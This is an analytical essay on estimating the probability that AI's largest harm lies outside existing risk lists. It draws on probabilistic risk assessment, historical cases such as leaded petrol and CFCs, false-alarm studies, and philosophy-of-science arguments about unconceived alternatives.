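# Whether past failures to foresee technology's harms apply to AI, and how to set a prior on harms no one has listed

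## What the prior is about

People who assess the dangers of a new technology usually list what could go wrong, then ask how likely and how bad each item is. A *risk list* is a named, dated set of such harms or scenarios, and artificial intelligence (AI) already has many of them. Any list can have gaps, and some earlier technologies did their worst damage through causes that forecasters had left out or ranked low. Anyone who relies on an AI risk list therefore needs to estimate what it lacks before the missing harm occurs. Statisticians call such an estimate a *prior*, the probability a person holds before counting the evidence specific to the case. One way to set it is to take a group of past technologies, count how often forecasters missed the largest harm, and apply that fraction to AI. It helps to define first what the fraction measures.

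### How a risk assessment adds up

The most developed method for turning a list into a number is *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), which engineers use for reactors and spacecraft. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used it since the 1970s, and its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) sets out the steps. Analysts first choose the outcome they want to prevent, such as damage to the fuel in a reactor core. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a break in a cooling-water pipe, and estimate how often each happens. For each starting event, they work out which further failures would lead to core damage, for example a pump and a valve both failing. They multiply the frequency of the starting event by the probability of those failures, then add up the results for every sequence that ends in the same outcome.

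The general form comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They define risk as a set of triplets,

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N,

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. If the scenarios do not overlap, the probability of suffering some level of damage or worse is the sum of the pᵢ for all scenarios at least that bad.

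No term in that sum can be negative, so omitting a scenario can only lower the total. An analyst may also put the probability of a listed scenario, such as a pipe break, too high or too low, but across many scenarios those errors can partly cancel. *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) concludes that PRA systematically underestimates the probability of accidents, and that the known causes can be a small fraction of the whole, especially for new systems.

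Suppose an assessment lists scenarios that together give a 2% chance of disaster over some period, and that unlisted scenarios add another 6%. The total is about 8% (7.88% if the two groups are independent, because both could happen). The assessment reports only 2%, about a quarter of the total. Everett and Dezfuli call this fraction, the risk from listed scenarios divided by the total risk, the *completeness factor*. More careful work on the listed scenarios hardly helps. The analysts might narrow their figure to a reassuring range of 1.9% to 2.1%, but the total risk would still be about 8%.

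Something like this seems to have happened with reactors. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares the record with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full-scope probabilistic risk assessment, which put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per year of reactor operation. Commercial reactors worldwide had since run for about 15,000 reactor-years, with three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is a rate of 1 in 5,000, four times the prediction. They judge that only Fukushima came from a known risk, which alone gives a rate of 1 in 15,000, fairly close to the 1975 figure. Three accidents are a small sample, and the study concerned American reactors, while two of the three accidents happened elsewhere. Still, an incomplete sum would produce this pattern,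 in which the estimate is about right for the listed risks but well below the total.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had worried less about the scenarios in it than about the ones its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point. They proposed adding a category called "other" to the table for every scenario not listed elsewhere, then asking what probability it deserves in light of the evidence. The prior is an estimate of that probability. It cannot come from the list, just as nobody could find the 6% in the example above by studying the 2%. Everett and Dezfuli start instead from the track record of similar systems. If launch vehicles have never done much better than one failure in 200 flights, an analysis that predicts far fewer has probably left something out.

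### Two quantities that people confuse

"How much are we missing?" can mean two things. One is the probability that the *dominant harm* (the one that turns out to be largest over a stated period) is an *unlisted harm* (one not on the list). The other is the share of total risk that comes from unlisted harms, which is one minus the completeness factor.

The unlisted share of the risk and the probability that the dominant harm is unlisted are sometimes equal, which may be why people confuse them. If every disaster in the 2% and 6% example would be equally bad, and only one occurs, both are about three quarters. They diverge when harms differ in size. If a listed harm is certain to happen and will cost $10 billion, and an unlisted one has a 5% chance of happening and would cost $1 trillion, the expected losses are $10 billion and $50 billion, so five sixths of the risk is unlisted. Yet the probability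 that the dominant harm is unlisted is only 5%, because that is the chance that the unlisted harm happens at all.

The dominant harm can also be unlisted when most of the risk is listed. Suppose ten listed harms are each certain to cost $10 billion, and one unlisted harm is certain to cost $11 billion. The unlisted harm is then the dominant one, though it makes up only about a tenth of the total risk.

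This distinction matters because different evidence bears on each quantity. A count of past technologies gives a *miss rate*, the share of them whose dominant harm forecasters missed under some stated rule, which bears on the first quantity. Comparisons like the one for reactors bear on the second. Someone who finds a miss rate of 60% and concludes that 60% of AI's risk is unlisted, and that a model's total should therefore be multiplied by 2.5, has mistaken the first quantity for the second.

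Another weakness of the five-sixths share above is that it came from multiplying probability by damage. Kaplan and Garrick object to treating risk as that product because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. This isn't a problem when all the scenarios lead to one outcome, such as a core melt, but it is for AI, where harms range from fraud to mass death.

### A list, a date and a period

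A harm is unlisted only relative to a particular list at a particular time. Kaplan and Garrick make a similar point about risk, which they conclude is relative to the observer and depends on what the observer knows. Their example is a man in Los Angeles who didn't know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was safe to reach inside, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

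*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and revise. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over the five years to late 2030. With that list and period, the prior can be defined as the probability that the most damaging harm from AI between late 2025 and late 2030 lies outside those 24 risks. The probability would change with a different list, a different period or a question about something other than the most damaging harm.

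- **The list.** The 24 entries are broad. An earlier synthesis had found that most of the 1,725 risks in 74 existing frameworks fitted into them. One entry, "competitive dynamics", covers any race among developers or states that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely. Almost any disaster could find a home in entries that wide, and the probability of an unlisted dominant harm would then sink towards zero without anyone having foreseen anything. A narrower list would give a higher figure. The person setting the prior has to decide how closely an entry must match the harm.
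- **The date.** Lists grow after the event. Whoever checks a harm against a list that its keepers have updated since will find very few gaps.
- **The period.** Over six months the largest harm will probably be something already under way. Over fifty years there is far more room for something new.

Calling a harm the "largest" also requires a way to measure it. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophic outcome as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Their 24 risks included harm to the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten kinds of damage on their severity scale covered AI systems directly, and the experts struggled to rate that risk. A listed harm may therefore be unable to rank as the largest because the scale doesn't measure it.

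Such a survey also isn't a finished probabilistic risk assessment. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if current practices continue. Adding those figures would count some disasters twice, since an AI system that helps somebody build a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

### Three ways for a harm to escape

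A harm is *unconceived* if no one thought of it. Benjamin and colleagues offer a near example in Chernobyl, where operators triggered the accident through the kind of wrong actions that risk analyses of the time did not cover. A harm is *underrated* if it was listed but ranked too low. They judge that this happened with the foam that struck the wing of the Space Shuttle Columbia. A harm is *unheeded* if forecasters ranked it correctly but the people in charge ignored them. This would be the case if a coastal plant's engineers ranked flooding as its greatest danger and the owner left the sea wall as it was.

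Only unconceived harms are sure to be missing from every list. Underrated and unheeded harms are already listed, so they don't raise the probability that the dominant harm is unlisted, however much damage they do. Counting all three kinds as misses gives a higher historical miss rate than counting only unconceived harms, and using that higher rate for AI will overstate the chance of an *unlisted* harm.

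Risk analysts have made similar distinctions. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, separates events unknown to everyone, events known to others but not to us, and events judged too improbable to occur. A report on such surprises from Offshore Norge, the Norwegian offshore industry body, also mentions events that people had ignored. Aven's second group, which includes the rattlesnake, does not fit neatly into the threefold scheme because the harm is unlisted but somebody had conceived of it. The NRC's guidance on uncertainty in PRA recognises a related group of risks that analysts know about but leave out, such as earthquakes at a plant that has no earthquake model. Analysts can put an upper bound on what a known omission might contribute. For unknown omissions, the NRC relies on safety margins.

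Adding researchers should help most with unconceived harms and those that only outsiders know about, because extra people bring extra knowledge and imagination. It should help less with underrated harms, which everyone may already have on the list without evidence of their size. Benjamin and colleagues note that tests of separate subsystems tend to miss accidents that arise from complex interactions, and that realistic tests of the whole system usually cost too much to repeat often. Another researcher may not help at all with an unheeded harm, because the causes are schedules, budgets and managers who put safety second. Benjamin and colleagues find that those pressures also make unknown and underrated risks worse. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) writes that nuclear power analysts know how to make more complete assessments but choose not to,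 too often because the regulations do not require them.

### Why AI might differ from the past

The argument that past miss rates overstate AI's gap is that AI has had more scrutiny than some older technologies. If a technology spread before anyone had the job of looking for its harms, people may have missed them only because nobody looked. AI has had *deliberate anticipation*, meaning organised work, by people assigned to it, to find a technology's harms before they occur. The 1,725 documented risks are one product of that work. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) formalises the idea by dividing possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. Teams that keep writing detailed scenarios move events out of the unimagined group, and insurers can then estimate their probability and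 cost. In the paper's model, under reasonable assumptions about what this work costs, the resulting estimates are better than those based on past events alone. However, the argument succeeds only if the search reaches the harm that ends up mattering, because even a long list of variations on the same few fears would leave the gap about the same size.

The opposite argument is that past miss rates understate the gap because AI is so open-ended. Carpenter and colleagues compare it with medicine. A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and needs only to learn how often the drug causes it. With the most advanced AI, they argue, nobody can fully list the possible events. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) likewise says that listing every way AI could cause harm is impossible,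 and its method samples the possibilities instead. It likens the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. The argument also depends on speed. If people adopt AI faster than they adopted earlier technologies, an unlisted harm can reach many people before the first cases lead anyone to list it. AI's breadth makes a larger unlisted *share* of harms plausible, since a technology with more uses has more ways to do harm, but the single largest harm could still be one that everybody already fears.

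## Counting what past forecasters missed

Judging whether AI's gap is smaller or larger than usual requires counting how often forecasters missed the largest harm of earlier technologies. Nobody appears to have published such a count, but several researchers have counted something close to it. Their work shows how to do the count and why two careful people could get very different answers.

### How to build the count

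The person counting should choose the technologies before looking at how they turned out. One workable rule would be to take every product that reached half of American households between 1900 and 1980, including the dull ones. The rule also has to define what counts as one technology. Leaded petrol is a separate case if the unit is a fuel additive. If the unit is the motor car, a count of each technology's largest harm may record crashes and leave out lead.

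The coder must also choose a date of introduction, because a warning only counts as foresight if it came early enough. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. The makers withdrew it in May 1925, during a public dispute, and a federal committee cleared it in January 1926. A coder who picks 1923 may find little beyond private letters, while one who picks 1926 can read the transcript of a conference on the subject.

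The coder then has to name the dominant harm over a stated period. Up to 1925, the worst known harm from leaded petrol was the poisoning of the workers who made the additive. Over the following decades it was a different harm, and which one can depend on how harm is measured. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, concentrate on damage to children's thinking and attention, which occurs at exposures too low to cause obvious symptoms. They also mention growing evidence linking lead to heart and kidney disease in adults, and someone who measures harm in deaths might reasonably put heart disease first.

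This step gets harder when there is no famous disaster. Anderson's *Rare Opportunity or History Revisited?* (2023) compares the public's hopes and fears for the telegraph with what followed, which is roughly the right method applied to a single technology. People argued about monopoly, and within a few decades Western Union had monopolised the American telegraph. Others worried about illicit romance by wire, and Henry David Thoreau expected a flood of useless information. Western Union also ran what one historian calls the country's largest child-labour army. It isn't obvious which of these was the telegraph's largest harm. But a coder who drops such cases because they are hard to judge will be left with the disasters, and choosing cases in advance was meant to prevent that bias.

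Last, the coder decides whether the harm was unconceived, underrated or unheeded. Only documents from the time can show what people expected. Later histories are a poor guide because they often describe a harm as an "unintended consequence", and people can expect a consequence without intending it. Andrews's *Better anticipating unintended consequences* gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller knowing that it causes drowsiness, and tells the patient not to drive.

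### Leaded petrol, coded twice

By 1922 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, had found that tetraethyl lead stopped "knock", a fault in how fuel burned that kept engineers from building more powerful engines. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". He expected lead dust to hang in the air of busy streets. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, the Surgeon General asked the industry whether it had considered the danger. Midgley replied that it had, though it had no experimental data, and that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. Two years later five workers died at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey and 35 others became severely ill. New York City and many other places banned the fuel.

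The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records the Surgeon General's conference on tetraethyl lead, held in Washington on 20 May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, compared lead poisoning to typhoid and said that not one good doctor in a thousand would recognise a mild case in somebody who had inhaled tetraethyl lead. Alice Hamilton, Harvard's professor of industrial medicine, called lead "a slow and cumulative poison" and said the danger would be extraordinarily widespread. She said you could control conditions in a factory but not in a whole country. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God" and wanted the decision to rest on facts instead of fears.

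If a harm counts as foreseen whenever someone warned of it, leaded petrol is clearly a success for the forecasters, since Clark warned of the harm before the fuel went on sale.

If a harm instead counts as foreseen only when *those deciding ranked it among the main harms*, leaded petrol is a miss. After the conference, the Surgeon General appointed a committee of seven. Their report, Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use. One member, David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School, had told the conference that a hazard was "perfectly clearly shown". The committee had spent only seven months studying 252 people, and its members admitted this weakness. They wrote that longer use might lead to poisoning or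 to "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character", and asked for the research to continue. According to Needleman and Gee, the Public Health Service never did that research, and the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors paid for all the studies over the next 40 years.

The label depends on whose forecast the coder uses. The committee listed the harm but gave it too little weight, so "underrated" seems the best label. Henderson might have preferred "unheeded", since he had ranked the danger correctly but lost the argument.

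Whether a harm counts as unconceived also depends on how closely a warning has to match it. Hamilton's remarks at the conference did not mention children, although doctors already knew that lead paint poisoned them. A coder who requires a warning that lead could permanently damage children's minds at exposures that cause no symptoms might well record the harm as unconceived. But if the dominant harm was heart disease in adults, the committee's phrase about degenerative diseases matches it fairly well.

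For some technologies the two rules agree. Midgley later invented CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Chemists worked out that danger only in the 1970s, decades after CFCs went on sale, so CFCs count as a miss under either rule. In a hypothetical sample of 20 technologies, suppose four resemble CFCs, nine resemble leaded petrol, and in the other seven the people in charge ranked the harm properly. The miss rate is 20% (4 in 20) under "someone warned" and 65% (13 in 20) under "those deciding ranked it". Any sample with many cases like leaded petrol will show a wide gap between the two rates.

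The rule should match the AI list in question. The list that Saeri and colleagues used pools the warnings of a great many people, so its historical counterpart is everything anyone had warned of, and the 20% figure would apply. A list drawn up by one company or regulator is more like the 1926 committee's. For that, a rate nearer 65% might be fair, after subtracting any cases where the committee's equivalent had listed the harm but underrated it.

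### What researchers have counted so far

Take the dominant harms of a set of technologies, and let *a* be the number that someone warned of and *c* the number that no one did. Under the "someone warned" rule,

miss rate = c / (a + c).

There were also warnings that came to nothing, and *b* is the number of those. The published work contains a good deal about *a* and *b* but very little about *c*.

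*True Warnings and False Alarms*, in *Resources*, reviews a book by the sociologist Allan Mazur that is the closest thing to a proper count. Mazur took 31 public controversies over the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971 from a list Edward Lawless published in 1977. He judged 18 of the warnings (58%) valid and 13 mistaken. This percentage can't be turned into a miss rate, because every case in the sample began with a warning, so the sample excluded harms that nobody warned of.

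The best-known collection of cases is *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013. It covers asbestos, leaded petrol, CFCs and many other hazards. The agency writes that in most of the cases, early warnings existed but no preventive action followed. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, say the same of every case in the 2001 volume. *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, a news report by edie, puts the number of those cases at 14.

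Taken at face value, those 14 cases give a miss rate of zero if a warning is enough, and 100% if forecasters get credit only when somebody acts. Neither figure is usable, partly because the agency was looking for lessons and so chose technologies that had done serious harm. Also, "early" in the 2001 volume's title means early compared with the eventual response, which can still be long after the product went on sale. The volume includes CFCs, for example, and the warning about them came decades after their launch. If warnings have to come before launch, at least one of the 14 cases is a miss, and probably more are.

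The volumes are better evidence on why the harms weren't prevented. In most of these cases, somebody knew about the harm, or strongly suspected it, years before anyone with power did much about it. If that pattern holds beyond the famous cases, harms no one had thought of account for only a minority of the failures.

*Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, found no clear case of prescient action, which could be read as evidence that foresight is rare. One researcher spent about 30 minutes on each of 20 leads, looking for people who had tried to head off a severe and complex problem decades ahead, without much support from other scientists or feedback on whether the effort was working. He scored each case from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, with most of the weight on how many years ahead people acted and how little feedback they had. The benchmark, at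 7.24, was Leó Szilárd, the physicist who tried in the 1930s to keep work on nuclear chain reactions secret. No case scored higher. Antibiotic resistance, which Alexander Fleming warned of in his 1945 Nobel lecture, came closest at 7.11, and the average was 5.6. AI Impacts thought six cases were worth more study.

The scores were rough, as one would expect after half an hour, and more than half of the cases had an upper estimate above Szilárd's score. The larger problem is that AI Impacts was looking for early *action*, while the miss rate concerns early *foresight*. Leaded petrol, for example, appears in the survey through Clair Patterson, the geochemist who campaigned against it long after it had spread. AI Impacts ruled him out because he was responding to a problem that already existed. Henderson and Hamilton, who saw the problem coming in 1925, are not among the cases. The survey also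 could not have shown how often people foresee harms and then do nothing, since a warning without a serious effort behind it would not have qualified. It is some evidence that people seldom act decades ahead on a forecast alone, but almost none about how often someone had listed the right harm.

### What would bias the count

Famous disasters are the easiest cases to find, and a harm that surprised people makes a better story than one they managed sensibly. Suppose forecasters missed the main harm of 20 in every 100 technologies, and historians are three times as likely to write about a miss as about a success. The literature would then contain 60 misses for every 80 successes, and counting from it would give a miss rate of 43%, more than double the true 20%.

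The opposite problem with averted harms is that people forget them. At the 1925 conference Hamilton described a solvent that British factories had used in varnish for warplanes during the First World War. It caused jaundice, and 12 workers died. The government told its chemists to find a substitute, and they had one in 1917. Hardly anyone would now think of aircraft varnish as a dangerous technology, so it would not make a list of cases to study.

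Choosing the technologies in advance does not fully solve this. If people foresee a technology's worst danger and prevent it, its largest remaining harm will be something else, quite possibly something no one foresaw. The technology then counts as a miss even though forecasters foresaw its worst danger. That is unfair if the count is meant to judge forecasters. But such cases may belong in a count used to set a prior on which AI harm will turn out to be the largest, because people will presumably prevent some of the listed AI harms too.

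Hindsight biases the miss rate in the other direction, making it too low. Someone who knows that lead harmed millions of people will read the committee's line about less obvious degenerative diseases as a prediction of that harm, though in 1926 it could have meant many things. The longer a coder searches an archive, the more likely they are to find a warning, and few people will search as hard for warnings about harms that never happened. The design of the *Late lessons* project encouraged this bias to some extent. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) list the questions for each case study, and the first, "When was first plausible early warning?", presupposes that there was one.

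Judgments of the warnings also change over time. Mazur revisited cases a generation old because judgments on many of them had changed since Lawless's book. A partial remedy is to give coders only documents from before a technology's launch, have them write down and rank the harms they find, and have someone else compare the results with what happened. Coders should search the same kinds of sources for the same length of time for every technology. Almost any coder will already know that lead harms children, so the method should work better for obscure products.

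The sample is also small. With 4 misses in 20 technologies, the estimated miss rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%, even if the coding is perfect and the sample random. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many technologies. The cases are not fully independent either, since leaded petrol and CFCs came from the same chemist, in the same country, within about a decade. Even a precise estimate would leave open whether old technologies are a fair comparison for AI.

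### Where false alarms fit

Forecasters also warn of harms that never arrive, and a record of their misses alone would make them look too complacent. The European Environment Agency faced this criticism over its 2001 volume. Its editors had asked industry for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary but received no suitable ones. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a regulatory false positive, meaning that a government had acted against a risk that wasn't real.

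Of the 88 supposed false alarms, four were accepted as genuine. One was the American programme to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu in 1976, which reached 40 million people before it became clear that no epidemic was coming. The others were warning labels on saccharin, American limits on food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn in 1971 for fear of a crop disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. In another third the science was still unsettled, and most of the rest did not count as false alarms for other reasons.

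Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with false negatives. They count four in 88 cases, or less than 5%. That result depends heavily on their definition, which requires that a regulator acted and that there was at least "high confidence" in the evidence that the risk was not real. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism does not count, because no regulator ever restricted the vaccine. Excluding it makes sense in a study of over-regulation, but as a forecast the claim was a very clear false alarm, and it led some British parents not to vaccinate their children. Mazur, who started from public controversies and did not require a regulator to have acted, found 13 false alarms in 31 cases, or 42%.

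The false alarm rate matters less than it might seem for the prior on unlisted harm, because adding a mistaken entry to a risk list does not change the chance that the true dominant harm is on it. False alarms do reduce the credit a list deserves for including the right answer. If the experts of 1925 had named 200 dangers of the motor car, with lead at number 140, a coder using the "someone warned" rule would record a success even though the warning helped nobody. Officials who hear many false alarms may also start to discount warnings, which makes them more likely to underrate a real harm.

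An impossible scenario on the list makes the estimated total risk too high, which can partly offset a real scenario that is missing. In the earlier example, an assessment reported a 2% chance of disaster and missed another 6%. If half of the reported 2% came from scenarios that could never happen, the true total would be about 7% instead of 8%. The assessment would have overstated the listed dangers by a factor of two, but the real risk would still be three and a half times the reported figure.

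## When past failures are evidence about present forecasters

A miss rate describes the people who assessed leaded petrol, CFCs and other technologies of the past. Applying it to AI takes an argument:

1. Forecasters often missed the dominant harm of past technologies.
2. The people now forecasting AI's harms resemble those forecasters in the respects that caused the misses.
3. So they are probably missing AI's dominant harm too.

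The argument that forecasters are probably missing AI's dominant harm can't be stronger than their past failure rate supports. If they missed the dominant harm of one technology in five, the argument gives a one-in-five chance that they are missing AI's.

Hardly anyone disputes that forecasters have missed some large harms, but people do dispute the second premise, which requires more than a general resemblance. The committee that cleared leaded petrol in 1926 relied on a study too short to reveal a slow poison. If AI's assessors also judge slow harms from short studies, the committee's mistake is evidence about them, even though AI is nothing like a fuel additive. The mistake is much weaker evidence if they follow people for decades.

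### Believing you have overlooked something

In *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, the economists Grant and Quiggin (2012) show that a standard kind of model doesn't allow you to believe you have overlooked something when you can't say what it is. They then give two reasons for holding this belief anyway.

They treat a decision as a game, drawn as a tree of every possible sequence of moves. A player who has never thought of some move sees the tree without the branches that include it. She believes a statement if it is true on every branch where she thinks she might be. Her tree contains only branches she has thought of, so the statement "there is something I am unaware of" is false on all of them. She therefore believes that she has overlooked nothing, however much of the real tree is missing.

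The result depends on how the model represents unawareness, and it fails in models where a person can know something implicitly without being explicitly aware of it. But the smaller tree reasonably represents a risk assessment, which contains only the scenarios its analysts wrote down.

Grant and Quiggin illustrate the problem with the sale of a firm. A lawsuit might lower the firm's value, and a business opportunity might raise it. The buyer has thought only of the opportunity, and the owner only of the lawsuit. If the price is what the firm would be worth if neither happened, both want to trade, because the buyer sees a possible gain with no risk of loss and the owner sees a way to avoid a possible loss without giving anything up. Each can see that the other has overlooked something, but neither can find what they have overlooked themselves.

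A person's own past gives her a reason to suspect that she is overlooking something. She remembers discovering possibilities she hadn't considered, so the statement "I am unaware of something" was true of her before those discoveries. She cannot name a time when it was false, because she would have had to know that nothing was missing. Since the statement has been true before and she has never found it false, it has inductive support, much as past sunrises support the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow.

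The other reason is that the buyer can see the owner has a blind spot, and if everyone else has blind spots, she probably has one too. So she has reason to distrust a deal that looks like free money. If either side makes it a rule to decline such deals, the sale won't happen.

These arguments support the belief that something is missing, but they don't show that it is large or how probable it is. A single past surprise is enough to support that belief, and no experience can count against it, because nobody ever observes that they have overlooked nothing. The arguments would apply equally to a forecaster surprised once in a hundred cases and one surprised every time. A miss rate is more informative because it also counts the successes.

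Grant and Quiggin also accept that people can sometimes treat their list as complete, a situation they call a "small world". Suppose a player has always noticed unforeseen possibilities at least five moves before they happened. With fewer than five moves left, she can reasonably assume that she knows everything relevant. Their general rule is to assume this only when what remains is simple enough. A companion paper, *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012), adds that decisions people have made many times before, with a well-developed theory behind them, may also qualify. By these standards, the case for treating a list of possible harms as complete is good for a spam filter over the next month and poor for general-purpose AI over 50 years.

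### Stanford's argument about scientists

Philosophers of science have had a similar debate about whether to believe current theories. Scientists often settle on a theory by ruling out its rivals. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, compares this to solving a murder in a secluded manor. If the killer must be one of five suspects and the evidence clears four, the fifth did it, but this reasoning fails if there was a sixth person in the manor.

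In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015), the philosopher Kyle Stanford restates his view that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories, even ones that the evidence of the time supported reasonably well. An older argument held that today's successful theories will turn out to be false because successful theories of the past did. Its critics could reply that today's theories are more precise and predict more. Stanford's argument is about scientists' ability to think of alternatives, and it is harder to maintain that today's scientists are more imaginative than the best of their predecessors. Similarly, better evidence about the harms on an AI risk list doesn't address the worry that the people who wrote it failed to think of others.

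Ruhmkorff, in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, puts the argument in terms of probability. Alongside the theories on the list there is a "catch-all" hypothesis, that every one of them is false. When evidence rules out a theory, its probability passes to whatever remains, including the catch-all. If the best theory starts with probability *b* and the catch-all with *c*, and no evidence counts against the catch-all, then ruling out all the other theories can raise the best one no higher than

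b / (b + c).

If both start at 30%, the best theory ends at 50%, however many rivals scientists eliminate.

Scientific realists, who defend current theories, have a reply that resembles the case for optimism about AI. The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber argue that a scientific community can find alternatives to current theories that none of its members could. Even if individual scientists are no more imaginative than before, modern communities are larger and better connected, so they may find more of these alternatives. Godfrey-Smith adds that extra people help only if they have suitable incentives.

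Stanford answers that the incentives have got worse. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, most scientists were amateurs who could pursue whatever they liked. Then science became a profession, and scientists' incomes came to depend on their colleagues' opinions of them. After the Second World War, scientists increasingly had to persuade a panel of their peers before doing the research. The growth of very large projects then put many younger scientists to work on their seniors' ideas. Stanford cites an experiment in which reviewers rated made-up studies of conventional treatments above equally strong ones of unorthodox treatments. He also reports that researchers under 40 received more than half of the competitive research grants from the US National Institutes of Health in 1980, but fewer than 17% in 2003. Better communication between scientists may not help, because in Kevin Zollman's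 models of scientific communities it leads to faster agreement but also makes it more likely that everyone settles on a wrong answer.

Stanford presents evidence that unorthodox research is hard to fund and that younger scientists have less independence. He concludes that scientists are now more likely to overlook alternatives than their predecessors were. The evidence doesn't quite establish this, because nobody has measured how many good theories went unconceived in 1850 and in 2000. Stanford admits that it is hard to weigh the changes in funding and independence against the advantages of a larger, more diverse scientific community. Still, his argument undermines the assumption that a bigger field must be better at finding what it has missed. Whether growth makes AI risk research better at this depends partly on who funds it and which ideas they reward.

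### Where harms differ from theories

Some of the objections to Stanford carry over to lists of harms, and others lose much of their force.

In *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, Mizrahi objects that Larry Laudan's list of failed theories, the best known of its kind, was cherry-picked to make a case against realism. Mizrahi is criticizing the older argument and allows that the objection may not apply to Stanford's, but it certainly applies to a miss rate taken from famous disasters.

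Mizrahi's main objection is that Stanford's reasoning defeats itself. Past philosophers also failed to think of serious objections to their theories, as when the behaviourists did not foresee Noam Chomsky's criticisms. By Stanford's logic we should doubt today's philosophical theories, including the view that we should not believe our scientific theories. Someone who sets a prior on unlisted AI harm is in a similar position, since they may have overlooked a reason why the past is a poor guide. But they are only assigning a probability, so they can admit this without contradicting themselves. An overlooked flaw could make the prior too high or too low, which is a reason to use a wider range, not to assume that the list is complete.

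Ruhmkorff argues that Stanford's history shows that people are bad at noticing alternatives when they exist, but not that any exist now, because our current theory may be the right one. This is a good objection to an argument built from a collection of failures. It is weaker against a miss rate calculated from technologies chosen in advance, because that rate also takes into account the cases where the list already included the harm that occurred.

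Stanford also has to show more than a forecaster of harms does, because his argument needs alternatives that the evidence of the time supported about as well as the accepted theory. Magnus gives the example of special relativity in 1785. Everything physicists had observed was moving too slowly for its effects to show, so they would have been right to ignore the theory, and their failure to think of it doesn't count against them. A missed harm, however, counts whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. If nobody had any reason to suspect CFCs when they went on sale, the forecasters were blameless, but CFCs still damaged the ozone layer, and that harm was still missing from the forecasters' list.

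Today's forecasters also have an advantage over scientists. Drawing on Thomas Kuhn's account of science, Magnus argues that scientists make progress by sharing a framework and *not* stopping to survey every alternative. People compiling a risk list are supposed to survey alternatives, and they can keep hundreds open at once without choosing one. If scientists miss alternatives partly because their work requires them to commit to one theory, this should be less of a problem for people paid to look for harms, though a shared idea of which harms are worth studying could limit them in a similar way.

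Ruhmkorff's arithmetic does apply to dominant harms, because only one harm can be the largest. Suppose listed harms A, B and C have chances of 30%, 20% and 20% of being the dominant harm, and the remaining 30% belongs to unlisted harms. If governments completely prevent B and C, and their combined 40% is split in proportion between A and unlisted harms, the chance that the dominant harm is unlisted rises to 50%.

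Scientists also run into entries that are too broad. In Ruhmkorff's example, humans evolved only in Africa, only elsewhere, in both, or not at all. These options cover every possibility, but as genetic evidence accumulated, the debate moved to how much ancient populations had interbred, which the options don't address. An entry for "misuse" on a risk list is unhelpful in the same way, because nobody can estimate the probability of a harm, or prepare for it, from the heading alone.

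### Whether AI has a reference class

A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which someone takes a base rate. For a car insurer, it might be all the drivers in one city. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that there is no such class for human extinction caused by AI, which they call "an event like no other". They accept that this is a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct class. An insurer's choice of class might change its estimate by 20%, which is tolerable. For AI, others have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They think we can draw qualitative insights from history, but not a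 probability that a government could justify to its citizens.

Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, finds that the prior for human extinction from artificial general intelligence by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one chooses and combines reference classes. Much of this more than thousandfold spread reflects the analyst's judgment about which cases are relevant.

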